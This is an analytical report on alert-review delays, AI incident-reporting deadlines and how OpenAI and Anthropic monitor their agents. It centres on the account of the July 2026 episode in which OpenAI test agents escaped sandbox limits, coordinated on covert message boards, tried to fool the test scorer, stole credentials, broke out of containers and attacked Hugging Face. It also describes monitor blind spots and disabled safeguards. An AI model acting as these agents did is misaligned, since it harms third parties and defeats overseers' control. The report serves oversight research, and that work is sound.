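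High percentiles make long waits visible. The 95th percentile is the wait that 95% of alerts do not exceed. If analysts read 900 alerts 10 minutes after they arrive and another 100 after five days, the 95th percentile is five days. The 90th is still 10 minutes, so a team that publishes only one percentile can pick a flattering one. High percentiles also need plenty of data, because with 20 alerts a month the 99th is just the longest wait.

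If a team can estimate the lead time, I expect the share of alerts reviewed within that time to be more useful than any average review time.

 In the password example the lead time is nine hours, and the team reviewed 90% of its alerts within it.

None of these figures would have shown a problem before Saturday, because a wait is counted only when it ends. The team's mean would have been 10 minutes all week. The age of the oldest unread alert would have revealed the problem by Monday afternoon. But one forgotten trivial alert can inflate that figure, and a team that reads the newest alerts first leaves old ones unread on purpose. The figure is harder to misread if the team reports it separately for each severity level, along with the number of alerts that have waited longer than their lead time.

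### Alerts and events missing from the figures

Averages that count only finished reviews can look good because they leave out the slowest cases. Suppose 100 alerts arrive on Monday and 100 on Tuesday. Reviewers read 60 of each day's alerts the same day, and on Tuesday they also read 10 left over from Monday. By Tuesday night they have read 130 alerts, 92% of them on the day they arrived. But they read only 60% of all 200 alerts on the day they arrived, and 30 of Monday's are still waiting.

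Grouping alerts by arrival date avoids this error. Percentiles can include unread alerts if the team counts each one as a wait of at least its current age. If people read six alerts in ten within an hour and the other four have been waiting for three days, the 90th percentile must be more than three days. Nobody can calculate the mean until the last four reviews are finished.

The same problem makes a team look worse when it catches up on old alerts. If it reads 50 new alerts an hour after each arrives and also clears 50 that are 30 days old, its mean wait for the month rises from one hour to 15 days. A manager who watches only the mean might tell the team to leave old alerts alone.

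Alerts that nobody reads can also lower the average review time. Suppose people read 50 alerts after four hours each, and software closes another 50 after one minute. If the team counts all 100, its mean falls to about two hours. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies report flags resolved by AI agents separately, including their share of the total and how long they took. The FBI's dispute with its auditors arose from a similar question about what needed human review. A target of acknowledging alerts within 15 minutes can also tempt analysts to click the button first and read the alert later.

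Events that no monitor detects never enter the data. If a monitor flags half of all intrusions in five minutes and misses the rest, its mean time to detect is five minutes. A better monitor that also detects intruders who have been inside for a year will have a much longer average.

### Dwell time and the intruder who leaves a note

The best-known dwell-time series comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The website Fixed Intel lists earlier medians of 146 days for 2015 and 10 for 2023.

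These figures cover only targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated, so they may not represent organisations that never called it in. Mandiant also sells help with intrusions, so readers alarmed by the figures are potential customers, and its report recommends Google's own framework for securing AI. Outsiders cannot check the underlying cases. The series still has some value, but its figures may change because Mandiant's mix of clients and attackers does.

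That mix seems to explain much of the latest rise. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Each category had a median dwell time of 122 days. The share of victims who first found the evidence themselves rose from 43% to 52%. According to longform.social, the median was nine days when victims detected the intrusion themselves and 25 when an outsider told them. Many organisations may therefore have become better at detection even though the overall median rose.

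In another 14% of cases, the attackers told the victim about the intrusion. Among ransomware cases, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, the share was 44%. A ransom note ends the dwell time, but it usually arrives after the damage is done. So a company that finds a note on day 3 has a shorter dwell time than one whose staff catch an intruder on day 14, before any theft.

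Ransomware cases, in which the attackers announce themselves, can pull down the median time to detection. Suppose seven intrusions last 4, 9, 14, 20, 30, 60 and 120 days before someone detects them, for a median of 20 days. Add three in which the attackers leave a ransom note after 2, 3 and 5 days, and the median falls to 11.5 days, although no defender has become faster. Ransomware became much more common during the decade in which Mandiant's median fell from 146 days to 14, so it probably explains some of the fall, though the medians alone cannot show how much.

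The start date can also be uncertain. Intrusions with a hidden access tool called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of the first entry is gone by the time investigators arrive. If they dated the intrusion from the oldest surviving log, they could miss more than 300 days.

Dwell time also doesn't measure how long defenders had to prevent the harm. Some criminals break in and then hand over access to a second group. Mandiant found that the median time to this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. An analyst won't read an alert in time to stop a 22-second handover, though the second group may wait before doing damage.

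### When the legal clock starts

Governments have begun to set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. These deadlines govern when a company must notify an authority, which may be before or long after it has contained the problem.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which does not take effect until 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026).

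The EU has two sets of deadlines. The first is in the part of the EU AI Act that covers "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, and is reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 73*. The starting date is 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but a later amending law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so the article's practical effect for now is uncertain. The second is in a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the code's deadlines, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes when they begin.

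| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident or, for the 24-hour deadline, the imminent risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so; for the 24-hour deadline, it discovers the risk |
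| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The developer becomes aware of the incident |

Every deadline in the table depends on what somebody knows. Suppose an AI agent causes a critical safety incident on 1 March and a monitor flags it the same day. A company that reads and understands the flag at once has to report to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. A company that leaves the flag unread until 21 March has until 24 March to report to New York and until 5 April to report to California. Both can meet every deadline, and a company that never reads the flag may never have to report, unless it learns of the incident another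 way.

Most software flags are false alarms, so it would be hard to treat an unread one as a company's discovery of an incident, though a lawyer could argue that it counts as one. New York's "reasonable belief" test addresses a different kind of delay, in which staff already know the important facts but managers put off a formal decision.

Other duties partly make up for this weakness. Under SB 53, large developers must publish and follow a plan that covers identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. So a company that promised to review urgent flags within a day but took three weeks could break the law even if it reported on time. But developers write their own plans and can leave out any such promise. Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which makes it riskier for a company to remain unaware of them.

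Signatories to the EU code have to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission worries that evidence of what led to an incident is often lost or overwritten before the provider becomes aware of it, and so considers continuous tracking essential. A signatory that never looked would breach its commitments even if the time limit for reporting never started to run, but the duty to look doesn't set a deadline for reading internal alerts.

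Counting the reporting deadline from the flag would directly penalize slow review. It would also force companies to report thousands of events that nobody had judged, or encourage them to make their monitors less sensitive. It would be more practical to keep the present deadlines and require each report to state when the action happened, when it was flagged and when a person first looked at it. All four rules could include this requirement, since each lets companies correct or complete a first report later.

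California and New York require reports to include the date of the incident but not the date of its discovery. Officials can still work out a minimum delay between the two. If a report about an incident on 1 March reaches California on 5 April, a company that met the 15-day deadline discovered it no earlier than 21 March, at least 20 days after it happened. The EU code requires more detail, including a timeline, the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. It also requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

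The rules also leave out many warning signals. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Both state laws cover models that a company uses only internally. In Europe, the AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty may not apply to a model that was never placed on the market.

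## How soon do AI developers review what their monitors flag?

Reporting laws let AI developers decide how quickly they review what their monitors flag. OpenAI's published times are mostly in minutes, while Anthropic reports that its staff almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, if they review it at all. But the two companies are timing different steps, and some of OpenAI's figures are targets.

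| Developer | Interval | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End of a coding session to automated review | Within 30 minutes | Reported practice |
| OpenAI | Flag to notification of staff | Within 30 minutes | Target |
| OpenAI | Page to pause, unless staff establish a false alarm | 30 minutes | Target |
| OpenAI | Agent's action to flag, September incident | Within 15 minutes | Measured once |
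| OpenAI | Flag to first human look, same incident | 3 minutes | Measured once |
| OpenAI | First human look to end of run, same incident | 2.5 hours | Measured once |
| Anthropic | Creation of a transcript to human review | Almost always within a week | Reported practice |

Pistillo and colleagues collected most of these figures from the companies' own documents. The two targets come from the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic gives no median or percentile with its "almost always within a week," so an outsider cannot tell whether the typical wait is one day or six.

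### Before the action or after the session

Some checks happen before an agent's action takes effect. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a feature called auto-review, in which a second model reads any command that needs elevated permissions before it runs, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. Anthropic offers a similar feature called auto mode. If an agent is about to delete a customer database, this kind of check can prevent the deletion. The check delays the agent but uses up none of the lead time, because the harm cannot begin until the check is over.

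A review after the session is too late to stop the deletion or to retrieve data the agent has sent to an outside server. But staff can still revoke a password the agent copied, or remove a backdoor from code it wrote before anyone runs that code. They can also keep the same model from doing the same thing in other sessions, which may matter more than the first session if the company is running thousands of copies.

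In preliminary experiments, OpenAI tested auto-review on recorded sessions from the Hugging Face attack. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. OpenAI did not say how many harmless commands auto-review would also have stopped, so the result gives little indication of how much the check would disrupt everyday use.

Catching most harmful actions may also not be enough against an agent that keeps trying. According to Pistillo and colleagues, blocking monitors generally stop one action at a time, and agents keep looking for ways around them. If a check catches 95% of harmful commands and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 20 versions of the same forbidden step has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. Real errors are not independent, since a reviewer that recognises one version will probably recognise others like it. But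 the risk from repeated attempts is still a reason for developers to count blocked attempts and pause the whole session after a few of them.

Pistillo and colleagues expect that more aggressive blocking would slow the work. Human attention is already scarce. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person to respond. If every blocked command needed human approval, the sessions would wait even longer.

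Checks on single commands can also miss a harmful plan made up of steps that look innocent. OpenAI's July 2026 post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw failures that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it added monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of an agent's actions. A monitor that reads the sequence can detect that an agent copied a password at ten o'clock and used it at eleven, but by then the agent already has the password.

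A blocking check stops only the kinds of action that someone has defined as risky, and users can change those categories or add exceptions. The companies warn against treating such checks as a guarantee.

### OpenAI's half-hour targets

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to Pistillo and colleagues, software reads the full history of each session, reportedly within 30 minutes of its end. They infer from OpenAI's figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions went on to further review, or 100 to 1,000 in every ten million.

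The software also reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI did this mainly for coding agents and less for research workloads, such as training runs and tests of new models. The Hugging Face attack came from a research workload. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools but has not claimed to have done so. Pistillo and colleagues, who cite OpenAI documents from March and November 2026, say the monitoring covers "most" deployment settings.

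According to the August report, OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of a flag. The most serious alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the staff who are paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI*, a news article on the report, that unresolved issues would pause the work automatically. OpenAI's own wording is weaker, because under it staff have to pause the work. In August the company was still building software to end an evaluation when nobody answers a page. Without that software, an agent keeps running if its alert arrives while the responder is asleep.

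Suppose the March monitoring and the August targets both apply, and an agent does something harmful one hour into an eight-hour coding session. If the monitor waits for the session to end, it starts seven hours after the action. Automated review, notification and human judgement may then take half an hour each, so the pause could come eight and a half hours after the action. Most of that time is spent waiting for the session to end, which none of the half-hour targets covers. Reading the session while it runs would therefore save more time than speeding up any later step.

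OpenAI's rule requires a pause unless staff have ruled out a real problem, so it applies even to an alert with a 5% chance of being true. Under the earlier inequality, pausing for such an alert is worthwhile only if an hour of harmful activity does more than 19 times as much damage as an hour's interruption. The rule is reasonable for rare and serious alerts. If alerts became common, responders would be tempted to declare them false just before the 30-minute deadline, or engineers might make the monitor less sensitive.

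OpenAI says its August monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it already understood the attack. The estimate also leaves out the time staff would have needed to work out what the alert meant and end the right runs.

In another August statement, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring chains of thought so that it could intervene sooner. The extra computing power can shorten the wait for a flag, but it does much less to shorten the delay after a flag is raised, as an incident in September showed.

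### The two and a half hours after the first look

In the September incident, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access by using DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026) reported that this happened on 20 September and that the agent was part of a training run.

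The first human look came well within OpenAI's 30-minute target for a notification. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's times but do not explain why the run continued for another two and a half hours.

The previous month, OpenAI had promised to clarify who could decide to pause or end an activity when a model misbehaved, and it was still developing tools to let responders find and halt the affected evaluations quickly. If either job was unfinished in September, the reviewer may have understood the problem early and then spent the time looking for someone with the authority to act or for a way to shut down the run. A more innocent explanation is that staff needed that long to understand what the agent had done, or they may have left the run going on purpose to collect evidence.

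If the 30-minute pause rule applied, staff should have paused the activity no later than about 48 minutes after the agent's action. The run ended two hours after that. This does not prove that anyone broke the rule, because the flag may not have been serious enough to page staff, or staff may have cut the agent off early and ended the whole run later.

How much the two hours mattered depends on how fast an agent could do harm. Suppose harm is equally likely to occur in any hour, as in the earlier race between review and harm, but containment comes at a fixed time.

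| Average time to harm | Chance of being in time at 48 minutes | Chance of being in time at 2 hours 48 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 45% | 6% |
| 12 hours | 94% | 79% |
| 3 days | 99% | 96% |

The extra two hours matter very little when the harm is slow, but they remove most of the chance of stopping an agent that needs only about an hour. A connection to an outside chatbot is closer to the fast case if the agent has something secret to send, because a message takes seconds and nobody can take it back.

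### From 100,000 flags to 50 readings

Anthropic's main review process is slower by design. Its monitors work "offline", meaning they read transcripts after the fact. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists offline monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, alongside security monitoring and the monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Checking a pull request can keep harmful code out of the shared copy if the check finishes before somebody accepts the change.

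The earlier figures of roughly 100,000 flags and 50 human readings a week come from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the offline monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the report, describes a second stage of software that removes false alarms and passes the remaining flags to human reviewers. The reviewers are researchers in AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems in check even if those systems work against their developers. They should therefore be competent to judge the flags, but they see only what the software passes on.

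An AI model also summarises the flagged material. Anthropic calls this "recursive summarization", which usually means condensing parts of a long text and then condensing the resulting summaries. The method lets a person follow a transcript that would take hours to read in full, but each round of summarising could drop a crucial detail. If each round keeps the detail 90% of the time, it survives three rounds only 73% of the time.

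Anthropic measures its delay from the creation of the transcript, which is stricter than starting at the flag because it includes the time the monitors take. Reviews are faster when a model is new, and people usually get to transcripts from early deployments within a few days. This makes sense because staff know least about how a new model behaves. But the delay figure covers only the transcripts that people review, and the filter makes the final decision on more than 99.9% of flags.

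A review exactly a week after a flag can still prevent slow harms. If the harm takes a month on average and is equally likely to occur at any time, the reviewer has a 79% chance of being in time. If it takes a day on average, the chance is about 0.1%. Weekly review is therefore reasonable for harms like gradual research sabotage, in which an agent spoils one experiment after another, but close to useless for stopping an agent that breaks into another company's systems over a weekend.

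Even a late review can protect other sessions that use the same model. If a reviewer takes a week to discover that the model has started to hide failed tests, engineers can still look for that behaviour everywhere from then on. But at the current rate, Anthropic's agents will have produced another 50 to 100 million transcripts during that week.

The two companies' figures for the share of sessions that go on to further review measure different things. OpenAI's range of 0.001% to 0.01% covers coding sessions that its system escalated, whereas Anthropic's range of 0.00005% to 0.0001% covers transcripts that people read after a second filter. OpenAI's share is 10 to 200 times Anthropic's, but a company's share can also rise just because its monitor gets worse at telling trivial misbehaviour from serious misbehaviour.

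### Should people read more of the flags?

The best argument for reading so few flags is that most are probably false alarms, as the base rates suggest. If each flag took the 10 to 20 minutes that security analysts need for an alert, reading all 100,000 would take about 420 to 830 people working full time. An expert can study fifty well-chosen transcripts properly.

This argument depends on the filter choosing well, and little published evidence shows that it does. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps" (quoted in Pistillo et al.). OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

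The filter may also share the monitor's weaknesses, much as the five security agents all missed the same 26 attack alerts. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors can even have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, so one shared mistake about what counts as harmless could let a harmful transcript pass every stage.

People who read an AI system's account of events may not correct it either. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, each participant's AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues do not report how often people would have chosen it without the agent. The participants were also making decisions about research, not looking for misconduct. The trial is therefore a reason to test whether human reviewers correct an AI system's account, but only weak evidence about whether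 they would.

Anthropic could check the filter by having people read a random sample of what it discards, but this would take a lot of work. By the earlier arithmetic for samples, if people read 300 discarded transcripts and found them all harmless, there could still be as many as 1,000 serious ones a week among the discarded flags. Lowering that limit to 50 a week would require reading about 6,000 discarded transcripts and finding nothing serious. If people read 50 transcripts a week, that would take more than two years.

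The planted faults that Pistillo and colleagues propose would require much less reading, adding only two weeks' worth. If 100 planted transcripts all reach a human reader who recognises every one, the filter and the reader together probably miss fewer than 3% of such cases. Testers can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of, so it would still be worth reading a small random sample, which might turn up something nobody expected.

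Reading 50 transcripts a week might be plenty if the filter had passed such a test, so the small number is not by itself a sign of neglect. But if the filter regularly discarded serious cases, reading 100 would help only if the extra transcripts came from those it had discarded.

Slow human review may also lead developers to rely on it less. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that long waits could push them to let AI agents intervene directly, by ending a job or cutting off another agent's access. For a fast-moving harm this could be an improvement, since an automatic pause takes seconds and a person can reverse it later. Letting an agent close a flag as harmless is riskier, because a person may never look at it.

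### Activity outside the monitors' reach

Review times apply only to activity that a monitor has read. According to rud.is, roughly half of the text from agents in scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) passes at some point through a monitor that reads both the request and the response. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. Pistillo and colleagues take the second admission from an October 2026 review of the risk report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

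Anthropic describes the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version of its report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is sensible, since a future model could otherwise learn them, but it also means the public cannot judge how serious they are. OpenAI disclosed a related problem in October, when it said that some of its agents had launched deployments with monitoring switched off.

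In a larger example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to catch help with biological weapons did not run on any of the contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models had around 133 million exchanges with them in that period. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Since no flags reached a reviewer, a promise to read flags within a week would have made no difference. Anyone looking for a dangerous exchange would have had to search the raw transcripts.

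A delay elsewhere at Anthropic was much longer than the company's weekly figure. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, the earliest of the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months.

Much of this is public only because Anthropic chose to disclose it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's 186-page risk report, thezvi found some of the information alarming but was grateful for it because the company didn't have to publish it. A developer that publishes nothing about its review process can look safer than one that reports its failures.

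Pistillo and colleagues quote review times for OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. They cite a Google DeepMind plan from June 2026 as further evidence that software does most of the reviewing. For its first Frontier Risk Report, the independent research group METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and studied how the companies monitored them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing.

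## What part did delay play in the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May, and two alerts had reached them before the break-in began. Even so, the dates point mostly to causes other than slow review.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for this test to measure the most a model can do. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server that ran a program called Artifactory. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of these are probably impossible.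 Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and the package server was one of the few things they could reach.

Nearly everything known about what OpenAI's staff saw and decided comes from OpenAI's own report of August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the main outside study, examined about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, but their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards and its response from the investigation.

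### Who knew what, and when

All times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages on the package server | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | At about this time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and cases of disallowed internet access |
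| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the server | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents probing the research network | On-call responders, who advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic, and a second alert follows | Incident responders, who find that agents have taken over the server |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt server online | The responders, but their leaders do not appreciate the message board |
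| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract secrets from a Hugging Face server | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out | Hugging Face's security team |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, but not that the agents are OpenAI's |
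| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's package server | OpenAI's responders, who begin stopping runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials | Both companies learn of the link |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July. These are the intervals that matter most for the question of delay.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First internet access, 26 May | First breach | About 6½ weeks |
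| June alert | First breach | 14 days |
| Security incident opened, 5 July | First breach | 5 days 9 hours |
| Return to the internet, 8 July | First breach | 3 days 4½ hours |
| First breach | Decisive alert, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Last recorded attack on Hugging Face, 13 July | Decisive alert | 5 days 22 hours |
| Decisive alert | Responders begin stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

### The June alert

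OpenAI lists the June alert and the investigation under the same date, so review seems to have been prompt. The responders got many of the facts right. They traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. Hacking is expected during a hacking test, so the alert may have looked like one of the many benign alerts that security analysts see every day. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the responders had heard about the internet access that another team saw in May.

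In the earlier value formula, p was close to 1 because the agents were doing something nobody had authorised. The downside of responding, C, was an interrupted test. If the responders thought stopping wasn't worth the trouble, they must have put the loss at stake, L, very low.

OpenAI had time to pause the run, study it for a week and still have a week left before the first breach. A slower review might have been better if it had found what the first one apparently missed. Agents had gained administrator rights over the package server the evening before the alert, and almost nine days passed before anyone at OpenAI identified the takeover. The agents began running their own code on the server on 29 June.

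But stopping that one run probably would not have protected Hugging Face. The following week's events are good evidence of this, because OpenAI then did much more than stop a run.

### A repair that lasted two days

Responders acted quickly on the July alert. They opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning. They blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported the main one to the company that makes Artifactory. According to Wijk and colleagues, the rebuild also erased the messages on the old board.

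Agents were on the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online and about three hours after the start of the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues studied. By that afternoon they had a new message board, where they spelled out messages in folder names. The repairs had not prevented this because it required only the permissions agents need to install software.

OpenAI had fixed particular weaknesses but had done little about the agents' readiness to look for more. Many of the July agents came from an internal research model that had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. When OpenAI later analysed one of that model's training runs, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during it.

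This delay may have done the most to expose Hugging Face. If the team that saw the message board in late May had got someone to close it that week, the model would have had less opportunity to learn from it. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the training came after the sighting, so the size of the effect is unknown. It may be small, since OpenAI also found that agents had picked up similar habits elsewhere in training, and the agents easily improvised a new board.

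OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or its significance. But one team had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had identified it on 27 June. If the leaders had known about it, they might have asked why agents on separate tasks were working together, and kept the evaluations closed until they had an answer.

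### Three days without an alert

OpenAI had about 76 hours to protect Hugging Face between the agents' return to the internet and the first breach. Its report mentions no alert from that period, although its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to get online on 9 July. The agent then found a way around them.

Wijk and colleagues give the fullest account of the agents' observable activity. The first message on the main board appeared at about 23:00 on 8 July. Within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files, and within six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others.

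Most of this effort went into fooling the software that scored the test. The agents had soon worked out how to compute their flags, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI had built the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Some agents hoped that files on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked, while others wanted solutions to their tasks. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board.

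The attack developed within hours of the first breach. Agents had posted Hugging Face's credentials to the board by 05:04 on 11 July, and at 16:07 one of them first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrative access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

If OpenAI had noticed the first breach immediately and then taken as long to respond as it did on 19 July, responders would have begun stopping runs at about 10:12. That would have been too late to keep the first credentials secret, but it would have been almost six hours before the agents could run commands. A review the next day would have come after nearly all the important steps.

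Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did, but none tried to alert a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered doing so.

Nobody has explained why the attack slowed down. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the researchers' software had ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but they did not check how the transcripts ended. If a routine limit or a crash stopped the agents, Hugging Face avoided a worse attack by luck.

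### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face staff were the first to detect the break-in. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had caught the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI, and that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from end to end.

Hugging Face later published a technical timeline. According to the extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. The extract covers about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. The fall on the 12th is consistent with the sudden disappearance of so many agents, but thousands of actions still took place before Hugging Face shut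 out the rest.

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of its data. As far as the report shows, nobody at OpenAI had yet asked whether the intruder might be one of its own models. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker as an unnamed AI agent framework.

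OpenAI learned the answer that day. While investigating its own alert of 19 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because it knew that an attacker had taken them. Willison (2026) singles out this detail as a favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face also reported that the name of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its own investigation. Neither company has said when Hugging Face's investigators first noticed that name, which might have led them to OpenAI sooner.

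In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. It also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's side. Both statements are true, but the episode OpenAI's team discovered took place inside OpenAI's own systems and began after the attack on Hugging Face was over.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

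That later episode is the clearest case of harm from a slow response. The alert at 12:03 concerned unusual requests tied to the package server's accounts. By the time responders began to stop the evaluation, agents had made these gains:

| Time | After the alert | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Stole credentials from an internal software system and read 956 stored secrets, some of them for OpenAI's own security monitoring |
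| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Broke out of their container and took full control of the machine underneath |
| 16:35 | 4 h 32 min | Started a process with high privileges, and soon afterwards gained access to a copy of a machine's disk |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | Created an administrator account on the package server |
| 16:50–17:00 | 4 h 47 min to 4 h 57 min | Took over part of the live test environment |
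| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | Captured the flag for one of the test's challenges |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders began to stop the runs |

The first of these gains came more than two and a half hours after the alert. If responders had stopped the runs within an hour, roughly what OpenAI's later targets require, they could have prevented everything in the table, though not every intrusion that day, because the agents already had some access when the alert came.

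OpenAI doesn't say when a person first looked at the alert, so outsiders can't tell how much of the five and a half hours was spent waiting, investigating or looking for a way to end the runs. In San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the alert arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 10:37. The alert may have waited until somebody woke up, or a night shift may have worked on it for several hours.

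The clean-up continued after the runs stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The account created at 16:48 lasted about eight hours, until 00:55. OpenAI reported that most workloads of the research model's family were shut down by 23 July, and that it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

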